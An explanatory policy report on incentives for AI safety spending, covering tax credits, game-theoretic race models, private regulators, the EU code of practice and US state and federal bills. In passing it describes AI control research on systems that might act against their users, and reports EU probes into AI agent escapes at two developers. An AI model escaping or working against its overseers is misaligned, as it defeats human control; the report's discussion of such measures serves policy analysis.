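Salience probably matters less for compute purchases than for safety spending. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centres can justify modelling the tax in detail, because a 5% sales-tax exemption is worth billions. It may not model the tax treatment of a forty-person safety team in the same detail.

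### One $10 million credit at three companies

Suppose a government offers a 25% tax credit on safety research, and a hyperscaler, a frontier developer and a start-up each spend $40 million a year on it. Each earns a $10 million credit. The hyperscaler owes enough tax to use its credit at once. The frontier developer is making a loss and can first use its credit in five years. The start-up has almost no revenue. It can set $500,000 of its credit against payroll taxes, as it can with the ordinary research credit, and has a 50% chance of surviving the eight years until it can use the rest.

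The table shows what the credit is worth today at a 10% discount rate. The second row gives the credit's value on one more dollar of safety research, which matters most when a firm decides whether to expand.

| | Hyperscaler | Loss-making frontier developer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the $10 million if it is non-refundable | $10 million | $6.2 million | $2.7 million |
| Value of the credit on one more dollar | 25 cents | 16 cents | 6 cents |
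| Value if it is refundable | $10 million | about $10 million | about $10 million |
| Who is likely to notice it | tax department | finance department | founders |
| Main obstacle to a response | compute managers don't see it | delay, and competing uses for chips | cash and paperwork |

A non-refundable credit therefore gives the most to the company that needs it least. The high elasticities economists have found for small firms don't apply to it, because those firms could receive cash. The start-up in this example gets only $500,000 in the near term, and a bank is unlikely to lend it much against a credit it may never use.

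If the credit is refundable, the start-up gains the most of the three relative to its size. The refund could pay ten researchers for a year, and the founders would know exactly where the money came from. But the refund comes after the end of the tax year, so the start-up would still have to find the first $40 million itself. Quarterly advance payments would help more start-ups, but officials would have to recover the money from those that failed to do the research.

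The refund would scarcely affect the frontier developer's total spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so $10 million would cover just over two hours of that spending. But the safety team might notice the refund if the company let the team keep it, because 25% more funding could pay for outside tests or more researchers.

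The hyperscaler's tax department would almost certainly claim the $10 million, but whether the company did more safety research would depend on someone telling the people who set the research budget. If nobody did, the government would have spent $10 million on research the company was already doing, and the tax return would look the same as if the company had done more.

These comparisons all assume that a developer weighs the price of safety research against what it gets in return. That assumption may be wrong.

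### Do developers weigh safety measures by cost?

Redwood Research is a non-profit that develops ways to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their users. It often uses a model in which a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. Its post *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes when this model is realistic and when it isn't.

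The model fits a developer that worries about the same risks as its critics but feels unable to stop, perhaps because a less careful rival is a year behind. Such a developer has a strong reason to find the cheapest way to reduce risk. If a tax credit cuts the price of a useful safety measure, it will probably buy more of that measure.

Redwood adds that this developer might spend more on safety if it became more powerful. If each further advance is worth less to the developer than the last, it loses less by giving up some progress for safety. A general subsidy could then improve safety even with no conditions attached. Redwood thinks the effect is weaker than it first appears, because advances spread to other companies through products, new employees and conversation, which shrinks the developer's lead.

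The model can also work when the company cares less about safety than some of its staff do. Valuable employees can threaten to leave unless the company does more. If it agrees to give up a fixed amount and lets those employees choose how to spend it, they will look for the best safety measures at the lowest cost. They can also see whether the company keeps its promise, because they work there.

The effect of a tax credit can depend on what employees have negotiated with the company. Suppose they have won a safety budget of $100 million, measured after tax relief. A 25% credit lets them spend about $133 million, so all of the government's money goes into safety research. If they had instead won a promise to run ten particular tests, the company would run the same tests and keep the credit.

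Employees at frontier developers have considerable bargaining power. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's staff at about 5,300 in September 2026, with annual revenue of over $6.6 million per employee. This is an average, so the company would not lose that amount every time someone left, but it suggests that Anthropic could lose more if a few senior researchers left than it could gain from a modest tax credit.

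Redwood argues that under other kinds of pressure, there is a much weaker connection between how well a safety measure works and whether a company adopts it. A company that wants to satisfy employees who haven't thought much about the risks, or an outside assessor who has to convince a particular audience, will choose whatever satisfies them most cheaply. Lawmakers may require particular measures that officials can check, and companies may have lobbied to change which measures are on the list.

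For example, a developer might be choosing between a $2 million report that would reassure the public and a $5 million monitoring system that would prevent more harm but is difficult to explain. If it mainly wants to reassure people, it will choose the report. A 25% credit on both would lower their prices to $1.5 million and $3.75 million, and the developer would still choose the report. Paying only for the monitoring system might change the decision, but the government would have to know in advance that it was the better measure.

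Redwood thinks such cases are plausibly more important than cases where a developer makes an efficient trade-off, though it expects both to occur. Its argument draws on close work with the subject but not on a count of real decisions. If Redwood is right, estimates of elasticity from ordinary companies could be misleading for AI safety in either direction. A developer might ignore a generous credit because nobody was pressing it to act, or make an expensive change without any credit because its employees demanded it.

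Anthropic's legal structure allows it to make decisions that don't maximise profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder decisions, so outside investors can't easily force it to cut safety spending. Neither arrangement specifies how much Anthropic should spend on safety or what it should fund.

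Mowshowitz read the filing as an attempt to look like a normal company, and thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He expected it to slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. About five weeks after the filing, Anthropic announced its six-week training delay. A document written to sell shares may be a poor guide to what a company will give up, although the delay may be a smaller sacrifice than those Mowshowitz had in mind.

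Redwood's account still leaves a role for incentives that pay for measures outsiders can check. One example it gives is AI control, which means precautions that should keep a system from doing serious harm even if it tries to. An assessor can test these precautions by having people or another AI attack them, but it is harder to test a claim that the system has good intentions. Redwood helped develop this field and is not a neutral judge of its value, but a tax official would have good reason to prefer research whose results can be tested.

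## What do models say about rewards, penalties and minimum standards?

In formal models, penalties usually deter unsafe development more reliably than rewards, but they do more damage when the risk turns out to be low. A subsidy or a minimum standard for one company in a supply chain can leave the public no safer, because the other companies may respond by doing less to ensure safety. None of the papers behind these results uses data on what AI developers did.

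### Safe and slow, or unsafe and fast

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race between two developers to dominate a market. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions, which take time and money, or skips them and moves faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, and developers that finish together share it. A developer that skips precautions may cause a disaster and lose everything it has won.

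Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but carries a 60% risk of disaster. At the safe speed, the prize is worth $100 million per month of the race. If both developers take precautions, each can expect $50 million a month. If only one skips them, it wins sooner, so the prize is worth $150 million a month, but it keeps the prize only 40% of the time and can expect $60 million a month. Its careful rival gets nothing. If both skip precautions, each can expect $30 million a month. Each developer therefore does better by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if neither skipped them.

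The outcome changes with the risk of disaster. For a speed advantage of 1.5:

- Above about 78%, developers choose safety without any incentive.
- Between 33% and 78%, both would be better off with safe development, but unsafe development takes over.
- Below 33%, both are better off with unsafe development, because the time they save outweighs the risk.

If s is the speed advantage, the lower threshold is 1 − 1/s. Below it, two unsafe developers gain because collecting the prize s times as fast makes up for the times they lose it. The upper threshold is 1 − 1/(3s). Above it, precautions earn more even when half of a developer's rivals are unsafe, and developers in the model copy whichever strategy earns more.

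In the upper part of the middle range, the problem is mainly a lack of trust. At a 70% risk, a developer with a careful rival can expect $50 million if it is careful too and only $45 million if it isn't, so it would take precautions if it were sure its rival would. Below a risk of about 67%, it would skip them even if it trusted its rival completely.

In many repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by cooperating in the first round and then copying each other's last move. This strategy fails in this model of an AI race because a developer that takes precautions in the first round falls behind an unsafe rival and never catches up.

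### Sanctions and rewards

The incentives in this model are changes in speed that developers impose on each other, so they are only a rough guide to government fines and subsidies. A careful developer can slow an unsafe rival by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. It can also speed up another careful developer by sharing staff or knowledge. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

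In the middle range, sanctions can work even when they slow the careful developer as much as the unsafe one. In a race that takes 100 rounds at the safe speed of 1, a sanction that lowers both developers' speed by 1.125 stops the careful developer and slows the unsafe one from 1.5 to 0.375. The unsafe developer still wins, but it takes about four times as long to get the prize, so it earns much less from being unsafe. By Han and colleagues' formula, developers that use this sanction prevail over unsafe ones when the risk is above about 56%, instead of 78%. A sanction strong enough to stop both developers works throughout the middle range.

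Rewards help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If each careful developer gives up 1.5 units of speed to provide the other with 3, both move at 2.5 and outpace an unsafe developer. But a careful developer that accepts help without giving any moves even faster, so few developers keep offering it. Rewards beat sanctions only when the giver's loss and the recipient's gain are both large, as in this example. A government that paid for the rewards itself would avoid this free-riding.

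Sanctions do harm when the risk is low. At a 10% risk, two developers who skip precautions can each expect $67.5 million a month, compared with $50 million if both take them. A sanction that is cheap to impose and has a strong effect can still push them into taking precautions, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards did not have this effect in their simulations. They conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the risk is unknown, and that sanctions may work better when it is clearly high.

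But the 33% threshold is based only on the developers' own money, because a disaster in the model wipes out the unsafe developer's winnings and harms nobody else. If a disaster also cost the public nine times the value of the prize, unsafe development would be worse overall at any risk above about 3%. For a technology that could do that much damage, over-regulation is much less of a worry than it appears in the model.

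### Letting developers bind themselves

A government rarely knows in advance which of these ranges a technology falls into. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way round this. Developers can pledge to work safely, and the pledge takes effect only if their rival makes it too. A developer that breaks its pledge faces a sanction from its rival or from an outside body. A developer that never pledged can take risks openly without punishment.

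In the middle range, pledges reduced unsafe development more than sanctions alone, and they avoided over-regulation when the risk was low. The payoffs above suggest why. At a 60% risk, both developers would rather pledge and earn $50 million than race unsafely for $30 million. At a 10% risk, racing unsafely would earn them $67.5 million, so neither would pledge. Their decisions therefore give the government information about the risk that it could not easily have measured itself.

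However, the developers consider only the risk to themselves. If most of the damage would fall on the public, both may refuse a pledge that the public badly needs.

### A provider and its customers

Many companies that sell AI products buy access to another company's model, so an incentive for one company can change what the other does. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing customers, such as travel agencies with a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, this damages the agency's reputation but not the provider's. However, the provider can charge more for a safer model.

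The provider invests in safety first and then bargains with each customer over fees. The customers add safety work of their own, for instance by training the model on more examples from their business, and then compete for sales. Each customer has a target for the total safety work behind its product, including the provider's:

target = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here λ is the cost of one more unit of the customer's own safety work, b is the size of the accident costs that such work can reduce, and A measures how strongly the customer's profit depends on its costs. The exponent β sets how quickly accidents become rarer as safety work increases.

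The target therefore varies as (1/cost)^(1/(1+β)). If β is 0.5, a 25% subsidy to customers raises the target by about 21%. Without help from the provider, a customer that did $1 million of safety work before the subsidy would do $1.21 million with it. The government would pay about $300,000 of this, and the customer's own spending would fall to about $910,000. The implied elasticity is about −0.67, weaker than most estimates for ordinary research.

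The target depends only on the ratio of b to λ, so fines that made accidents a third more expensive would raise it by the same 21%. The fines would cost the government nothing, but Tsoy notes that they would lower profits and might slow AI adoption.

A subsidy to the provider can fail completely. Suppose each customer's target is 100 units, of which the provider's work supplies 40 and the customer adds 60. The provider's data is less relevant to any one customer, so assume it must do four times as much work to double its contribution. A 25% subsidy then leads the provider to do 78% more safety work, which raises its contribution from 40 units to 53. Each customer cuts its own work from 60 units to 47, and the total stays at 100. The subsidy would look very successful in the provider's accounts, but the travel agency's chatbot would be just as likely to give bad advice.

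The subsidy still does some good, because the provider's work serves every customer and replaces work that each was doing separately. Tsoy finds that the provider may invest less than would be best for the industry, since its fees recover only part of what customers save. But products become safer only once the provider meets the whole target itself and customers stop adding anything, which in this example would take a subsidy of more than 60%.

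A minimum standard for the provider's model has the same weakness. If the government requires 60 units from the provider instead of 40, customers reduce their own work to 40. A standard for the finished product has no effect if it is set below 100 units and raises safety if it is set higher, although a very strict one could lead customers not to use AI at all. Moving existing liability from customers to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider charges more to cover it.

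Tsoy's model covers errors such as offensive answers and unqualified advice, which become rarer as companies add training data. It assumes that more safety work never makes an AI system less useful. It also excludes catastrophic risk. A travel agency has good reason to pay for a chatbot that doesn't mislead its customers, but little reason to pay for research on keeping much more powerful systems under control.

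### When a weak standard makes products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak safety standard can make AI less safe than having no standard. In their model, a general developer creates an AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. They agree how to share the revenue before either invests. Revenue rises with the safety of the finished product, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

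In their example, the revenue and cost parameters are all 1. If the companies split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 units of safety without regulation, for a total of 0.50. The government then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, which it already does. The general developer realises that the specialist will now have to reach 0.49 even without help, so it stops investing and still collects half the revenue. Its profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25, the specialist's falls almost to zero, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

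The drop can be larger. With these numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, and the lowest standards in that range reduce it by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this kind of model, some weak standard reduces safety no matter how the companies split the revenue, as long as both get a share.

Standards for both companies can work much better. If the general developer has to reach 0.50 and the finished product 1.00, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. The companies would have wanted this deal even without regulation, but the specialist would have had a reason to do less than it promised once the general developer had invested. The standards assure each company that the other will do its part.

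Tsoy finds no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model having quadratic costs and treating competition and bargaining more simply. The form of the costs determines how the second company responds when the first does less. In Tsoy's model, customers make up any shortfall until they reach their own target, so a standard below that target gives the provider no new chance to save money. The specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model adds the same 0.25 units however little the general developer has done, unless a standard forces it to do more.

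The timing of the bargain also matters. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fees after it has invested, so it earns less if it leaves more of the work to its customers. The general developer in Laufer and colleagues' model secures its share of the revenue before it invests.

Which model fits better probably depends on the contract. Tsoy's seems closer when a provider can change its prices after releasing an AI model, and the other seems closer when the provider has a long revenue-sharing agreement. Legislators can reduce the danger by setting meaningful standards for both companies, since neither kind of standard lowers safety in Tsoy's model.

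### Paying private regulators

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, examine a proposal for checking whether AI companies meet a standard. Governments would license private regulators and require every AI company to hire one. The regulators would compete for business, which could encourage them to invent better tests but also to save money by testing badly.

Paying regulators a bounty for catching unsafe companies can fail to keep them thorough. Suppose thorough testing costs a regulator $1 million more than superficial testing. Thorough testing catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and superficial testing never does. The government offers a bounty of $1.2 million for each unsafe company a regulator catches. Companies can see how good their regulator is before they decide how to behave, so they work safely under a thorough one. That regulator catches nobody, earns no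 bounty and ends up $1 million worse off than a superficial one. Regulators learn to test superficially, and companies return to unsafe development.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator, then taking the money back from any that missed an unsafe company. A thorough regulator now deters unsafe development, keeps its $1.2 million and comes out $200,000 ahead, while a superficial one loses the payment. If superficial testing sometimes caught unsafe companies, the payment would have to be larger. In a race between two companies, for example, a regulator with a 50% chance of catching each would keep its money a quarter of the time, so the payment would have to exceed $1.33 million.

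Even this scheme doesn't keep every regulator thorough. If all companies work safely whatever their regulator does, some regulators become complacent and unsafe development can return. If companies are unsafe whatever their regulator does, a thorough regulator catches both companies only 36% of the time, so a payment of $1.2 million doesn't cover its costs. A payment above about $2.8 million would cover them, but it would also keep regulators strict where the risks are low.

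The larger difficulty is that the government has to find the unsafe systems that private regulators missed. Bova and colleagues accept that this would require a strong monitoring capacity. They still find that private regulators balance safety against over-regulation better than direct government regulation does when the risks are uncertain. But a government that can find what private regulators missed may already be able to do much of the work it pays them for.

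### Charging for harm or approving in stages

A government could charge developers for the harm they cause instead of judging safety in advance. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows that this works only if developers and the rest of society agree about the risk.

Suppose a new system would earn its developer $1 billion but might cause $20 billion of damage. If society puts the chance of this damage at 10%, the expected damage is $2 billion and the developer should not release the system. But if the developer puts the chance at 2%, it expects to pay only $400 million under full liability, so it releases the system even if it could afford to pay for all the damage.

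A $2 billion tax charged before release would prevent the release. But developers can also test a system on a limited number of users before deciding on a full release, and a tax is poorly suited to this choice. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well, so it overestimates the value of testing and may expose too many people to the system. The right tax depends on how optimistic the developer is, which the government can't observe. Developers also have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic, because pessimistic developers would pay less tax. A single rate would lead some developers to test too much and others too little.

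Guerreiro and colleagues propose regulating AI releases in two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow full release or a test with a maximum number of users. After seeing the results, it either approves the system or withdraws it. In the model, this achieves the best possible outcome even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. A tax could do the same only if it worked like a rule, for instance by confiscating all the revenue of a developer that exceeded the permitted number of users. More than 50 financial regulators already run limited trials of new products, following a British scheme from 2015.

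The result depends on some generous assumptions. The regulator must judge the risk correctly and see the test results, and the developer must be able to withdraw the system without lasting harm. That is impossible once people have downloaded the system to their own computers, and withdrawal would come too late if the system caused serious damage inside the company before release. The theoretical model also has only one developer, so it leaves out the pressure to release first that drives the race in Han and colleagues' work.

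### Spending, test results or harm

These instruments differ in what a government has to observe and how early it can do so.

| Instrument | What the government has to observe | When it can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for safety work | spending by the provider and its customers | after they spend the money |
| Minimum standards | test results for the model and the finished product | before sale |
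| Staged approval | results of a limited release | before full release |
| Repayable fees for private regulators | unsafe systems that the regulators missed | after the regulators have checked them |
| Voluntary pledges with sanctions | whether developers kept their promises | during development |
| Fines and liability | harm, and which company caused it | after an accident |

Spending is probably the easiest measure to observe because companies already keep accounts, but it measures safety poorly. Harm is much closer to what the public cares about. A government can collect plenty of evidence about common errors. A chatbot that handles thousands of conversations a day leaves a steady record of mistakes, and officials can raise fines if the mistakes continue.

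A catastrophe may leave no record until it is too late to act, so governments have to depend more on test results. Tests don't have to be perfect to deter unsafe development. In Bova and colleagues' simulations, a detection rate of about 60% made companies choose safety in roughly the cases where it was better for them as a group. But the regulator in those simulations could slow any company it caught to half the safe speed, which would be ruinous in a race. Taking back a tax credit would be a much milder penalty, so regulators would have to catch unsafe companies more often to deter them equally well.

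## Have developers changed their safety practice when the law rewards it?

No frontier developer has yet clearly changed its safety practice to earn a legal reward. The most developed reward is in the EU, where companies that sign a code of practice get easier supervision. Most leading developers have signed, but many already had safety policies like those in the code. California considered a stronger reward, protection from liability, but dropped it before the bill became law. The largest changes in safety practice in 2026 followed security incidents.

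### What signing the EU code earns

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and to respect copyright. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks or AI acting outside human control. These duties began on 2 August 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, presents the code as one way to meet them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can choose whether to sign it, but they must obey the Act either way.

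The European Commission promises to focus on whether companies that sign the code are following it. A company that doesn't sign has to report its own measures and explain why they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission also gave signatories a year of leniency, until 2 August 2026, by treating those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Since then it has been able to fine any developer, although the Act requires it to consider commitments under the code when setting the amount.

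The saving in paperwork is worth little to a large developer. If the comparison and the extra requests cost OpenAI $5 million a year, that would be less than four hours of its 2025 revenue. The possible fine is much larger, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher, according to *KI-Angriffe*, a Swiss news report. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million. Signing doesn't remove this risk, but it gives a developer a clearer idea of how to avoid a fine.

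In return, the safety chapter requires resources as well as documents. Under its eighth commitment, a developer must give the people who manage systemic risk appropriate staff, money, information and compute, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). "Appropriate" is broad enough that a developer that gives safety 2% of its research compute and one that gives it 10% could both claim to comply.

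### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first signatories. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 companies, including Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI. Some small companies from an earlier Commission list, such as Accexible, were no longer on it. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but it is unclear whether these companies did.

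Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission replies that the code adds no obligations. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, which would put its maximum fine at about $6 billion. It had more to gain from legal certainty than almost any other developer, but it decided that the code's conditions outweighed that benefit.

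OpenAI had commercial reasons to sign the code. It announced its intention to sign in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, alongside a programme to expand its business with European governments and companies. It also noted that EU countries were among its largest markets for subscribers. A signature can reassure these customers as well as the regulator, so OpenAI might have signed even without the promise of easier supervision.

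### What changed at the companies that signed

Many developers had written safety policies before the code existed. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and handle catastrophic risks. Meta was one of them but did not sign the code, so a company could adopt this practice without signing.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a great deal without devising new practices.

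Anthropic and Cohere had both signed the code, so a signature is a poor guide to how detailed a company's framework is. The safety chapter may not apply to Cohere, though, if its models are not advanced enough. The scores also measure what companies promised, not what they did. But the study came out in December 2025, eight months before the Commission could impose fines, so researchers could score the same companies again to see whether their promises became more specific once fines were possible.

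In May 2026, as enforcement approached, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with the EU code and California's law on frontier AI (OpenAI, 2026). The company said its Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023, was still the foundation of its approach, so the new document seems to explain existing practice to regulators more than it changes that practice.

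OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) gives a longer account of how the company has strengthened its work in line with EU rules. Several of its examples are older than the code, including outside experts who test models and published reports on major releases. The extension of hidden marks from AI-generated images to audio looks newer. OpenAI links its wider work on such marks to a separate EU code on AI-generated content. This may be a real response to a code, but it helps people recognise fake recordings and does little about catastrophic risks.

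### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, describes the Commission's earlier approach as very cooperative.

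One group of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. This suggests that companies can earn lighter treatment by publishing a summary or joining the talks. Many companies also seem to have ignored the duty to publish while there was no penalty. Some may have had a good excuse, because companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

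A second group of requests covered safety, security and outside testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies as recipients. The two American developers had signed the code but still faced questions about the summer's hacking incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked them how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. Their answers would be better evidence of changes in practice than most of what developers publish.

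In December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and the Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information.

A developer still deciding whether to sign the code could conclude that it would lose the benefit of easier supervision when something goes wrong, which is when it would value that benefit most. This weakens the reward for signing, but a code that shielded developers after an accident would also give them less reason to prevent one.

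The code has another weakness if officials can't check what signatories report. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to verify claims about compute use and test results. Without checks, a company could earn the benefits of signing by describing its existing work more carefully, much as it could relabel research to claim a tax credit.

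### California's missing liability shield

California came close to offering a stronger reward. An early version of SB 813, a bill on outside checks of AI, would have let private bodies certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. BillTrack50 and LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* both describe this version.

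Such a presumption can save a developer a lot of money. Suppose a developer expects $200 million of claims over a model and thinks it has a 40% chance of losing them. If certification lowers that chance to 25%, it saves the developer $30 million on average. The developer would have good reason to pay for a demanding assessment, but also to look for the least demanding certifier. People harmed by a certified model would find it harder to win compensation.

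The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains no such presumption. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California will designate independent verification organisations with expertise in AI risks, but no developer has to hire one. If a developer is sued, the fact that it had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court could probably have considered an audit without this law. In the example, an audit that lowered the chance of losing from 40% to 38% would be worth $4 million. A critical audit could help the plaintiff.

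The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the scheme as voluntary, with a start date of 1 January. But the state agency has until January 2028 to decide how organisations qualify, so developers could not yet respond in 2026.

CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. The registry could make audits more credible, but it doesn't pay developers to commission them. SB 813 lets a designated organisation charge the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. An auditor that hopes to be hired again would still have some reason to be lenient.

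### A small safe harbour in Texas

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of intentional misuses, such as developing AI to encourage people to harm themselves. A company that discovers a violation through an internal review has a legal defence if it substantially follows the generative AI guidance of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, or a similar recognised risk framework.

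For a frontier developer, the reward is tiny. The maximum fine is $200,000 for a violation that the company can't correct, and companies get 60 days to correct the others. Anthropic or OpenAI would hardly change its safety research to avoid a fine of that size. NIST's guidance is also mainly about process. It suggests how to identify, measure and manage risks, but it doesn't set a minimum score for models or a minimum amount for companies to spend. A start-up might adopt it both to reassure customers and to gain a legal defence.

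### Do firms stay below the thresholds?

Many AI laws apply only above a certain size, which could reward developers for staying small. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) puts its heaviest duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

Companies in other industries do respond to such limits. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French labour rules, many of which apply once a company has 50 employees. Unusually many French companies had just under 50 employees. For a small manufacturer, hiring one more person could cost more than that person would bring in.

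The revenue limit is unlikely to affect a frontier developer in the same way. Suppose a developer with $490 million in revenue would have to spend $5 million a year on compliance once it passed $500 million. If it keeps 25% of new revenue as profit, another $20 million of sales would cover the cost. A company doubling its revenue every year would add that much in about three weeks. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was already 26 times the limit.

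A compute limit is easier to avoid. The EU presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵ training calculations, which would cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, on the assumptions used earlier for India's EKA-1 model. A small developer planning a slightly larger training run could trim it by a tenth and lose little performance. It would then avoid the presumption and, with it, the duty to assess the model's worst risks.

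Researchers would struggle to detect this because developers rarely disclose their training compute and a smaller run can have other causes. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company was getting better results from improving a smaller model after its initial training.

### Promises that carry a fine

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine a developer that violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, although it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending that much on compute and infrastructure about every half hour, so the bad publicity would probably matter more than the fine.

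The larger problem is that the law can reward vague promises. The state can check whether a developer kept a promise to stop training when a model passes a particular danger test, but if the developer promised only to consider stopping, a violation will be hard to prove. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks already used such language for important decisions, including pauses, and that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, after their study, so it can't fully explain either finding.

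In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. That month, Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is that if one careful developer stops while its rivals continue, it loses its position and the world may be no safer. This concern is reasonable, but the change removes the promise when commercial pressure is strongest.

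Anthropic removed the pledge a month after SB 53 took effect, and a company that makes fewer firm promises can be fined for less. The timing alone does not show that the law caused the change, because competition is enough to explain it. Anthropic still delayed its next training run in November, so removing the pledge did not rule out slowing down.

OpenAI's two frameworks are another way to limit legal exposure. The company says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law, while its new governance document focuses on legal requirements. Regulators get a clearer account of how OpenAI complies, and OpenAI avoids turning every voluntary practice into evidence they could use against it. Without some such protection, a developer might not write down its more ambitious practices.

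### A federal bargain over state rules

Federal legislators have offered developers relief from state laws alongside new national duties. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, and states could still regulate how people use AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into several bills.

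The FRONTIER Act, which covers catastrophic risk, would require developers of the most capable systems to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations. Trahan's office says the bill would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level.

Relief from state rules would save developers money, but a company that ran twice as many safety tests would receive the same exemption as one that did the minimum. The exemption therefore gives developers a reason to support the federal bill, but any change in their safety practice would have to come from the duties the bill imposes. Congress could make the relief a safety incentive by limiting it to developers that pass an outside review.

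Anthropic has responded to the prospect of federal law by writing its own bill. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the US law firm Baker Botts, covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Outside evaluators would review the developers regularly and tell the Commerce Department about any imminent severe risk within 72 hours. The bill would override some state laws on the same subjects.

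It builds on an earlier Anthropic framework, which covers companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The budget threshold would cover a well-funded laboratory that has no products, and would make it harder for companies to avoid the rules by postponing revenue.

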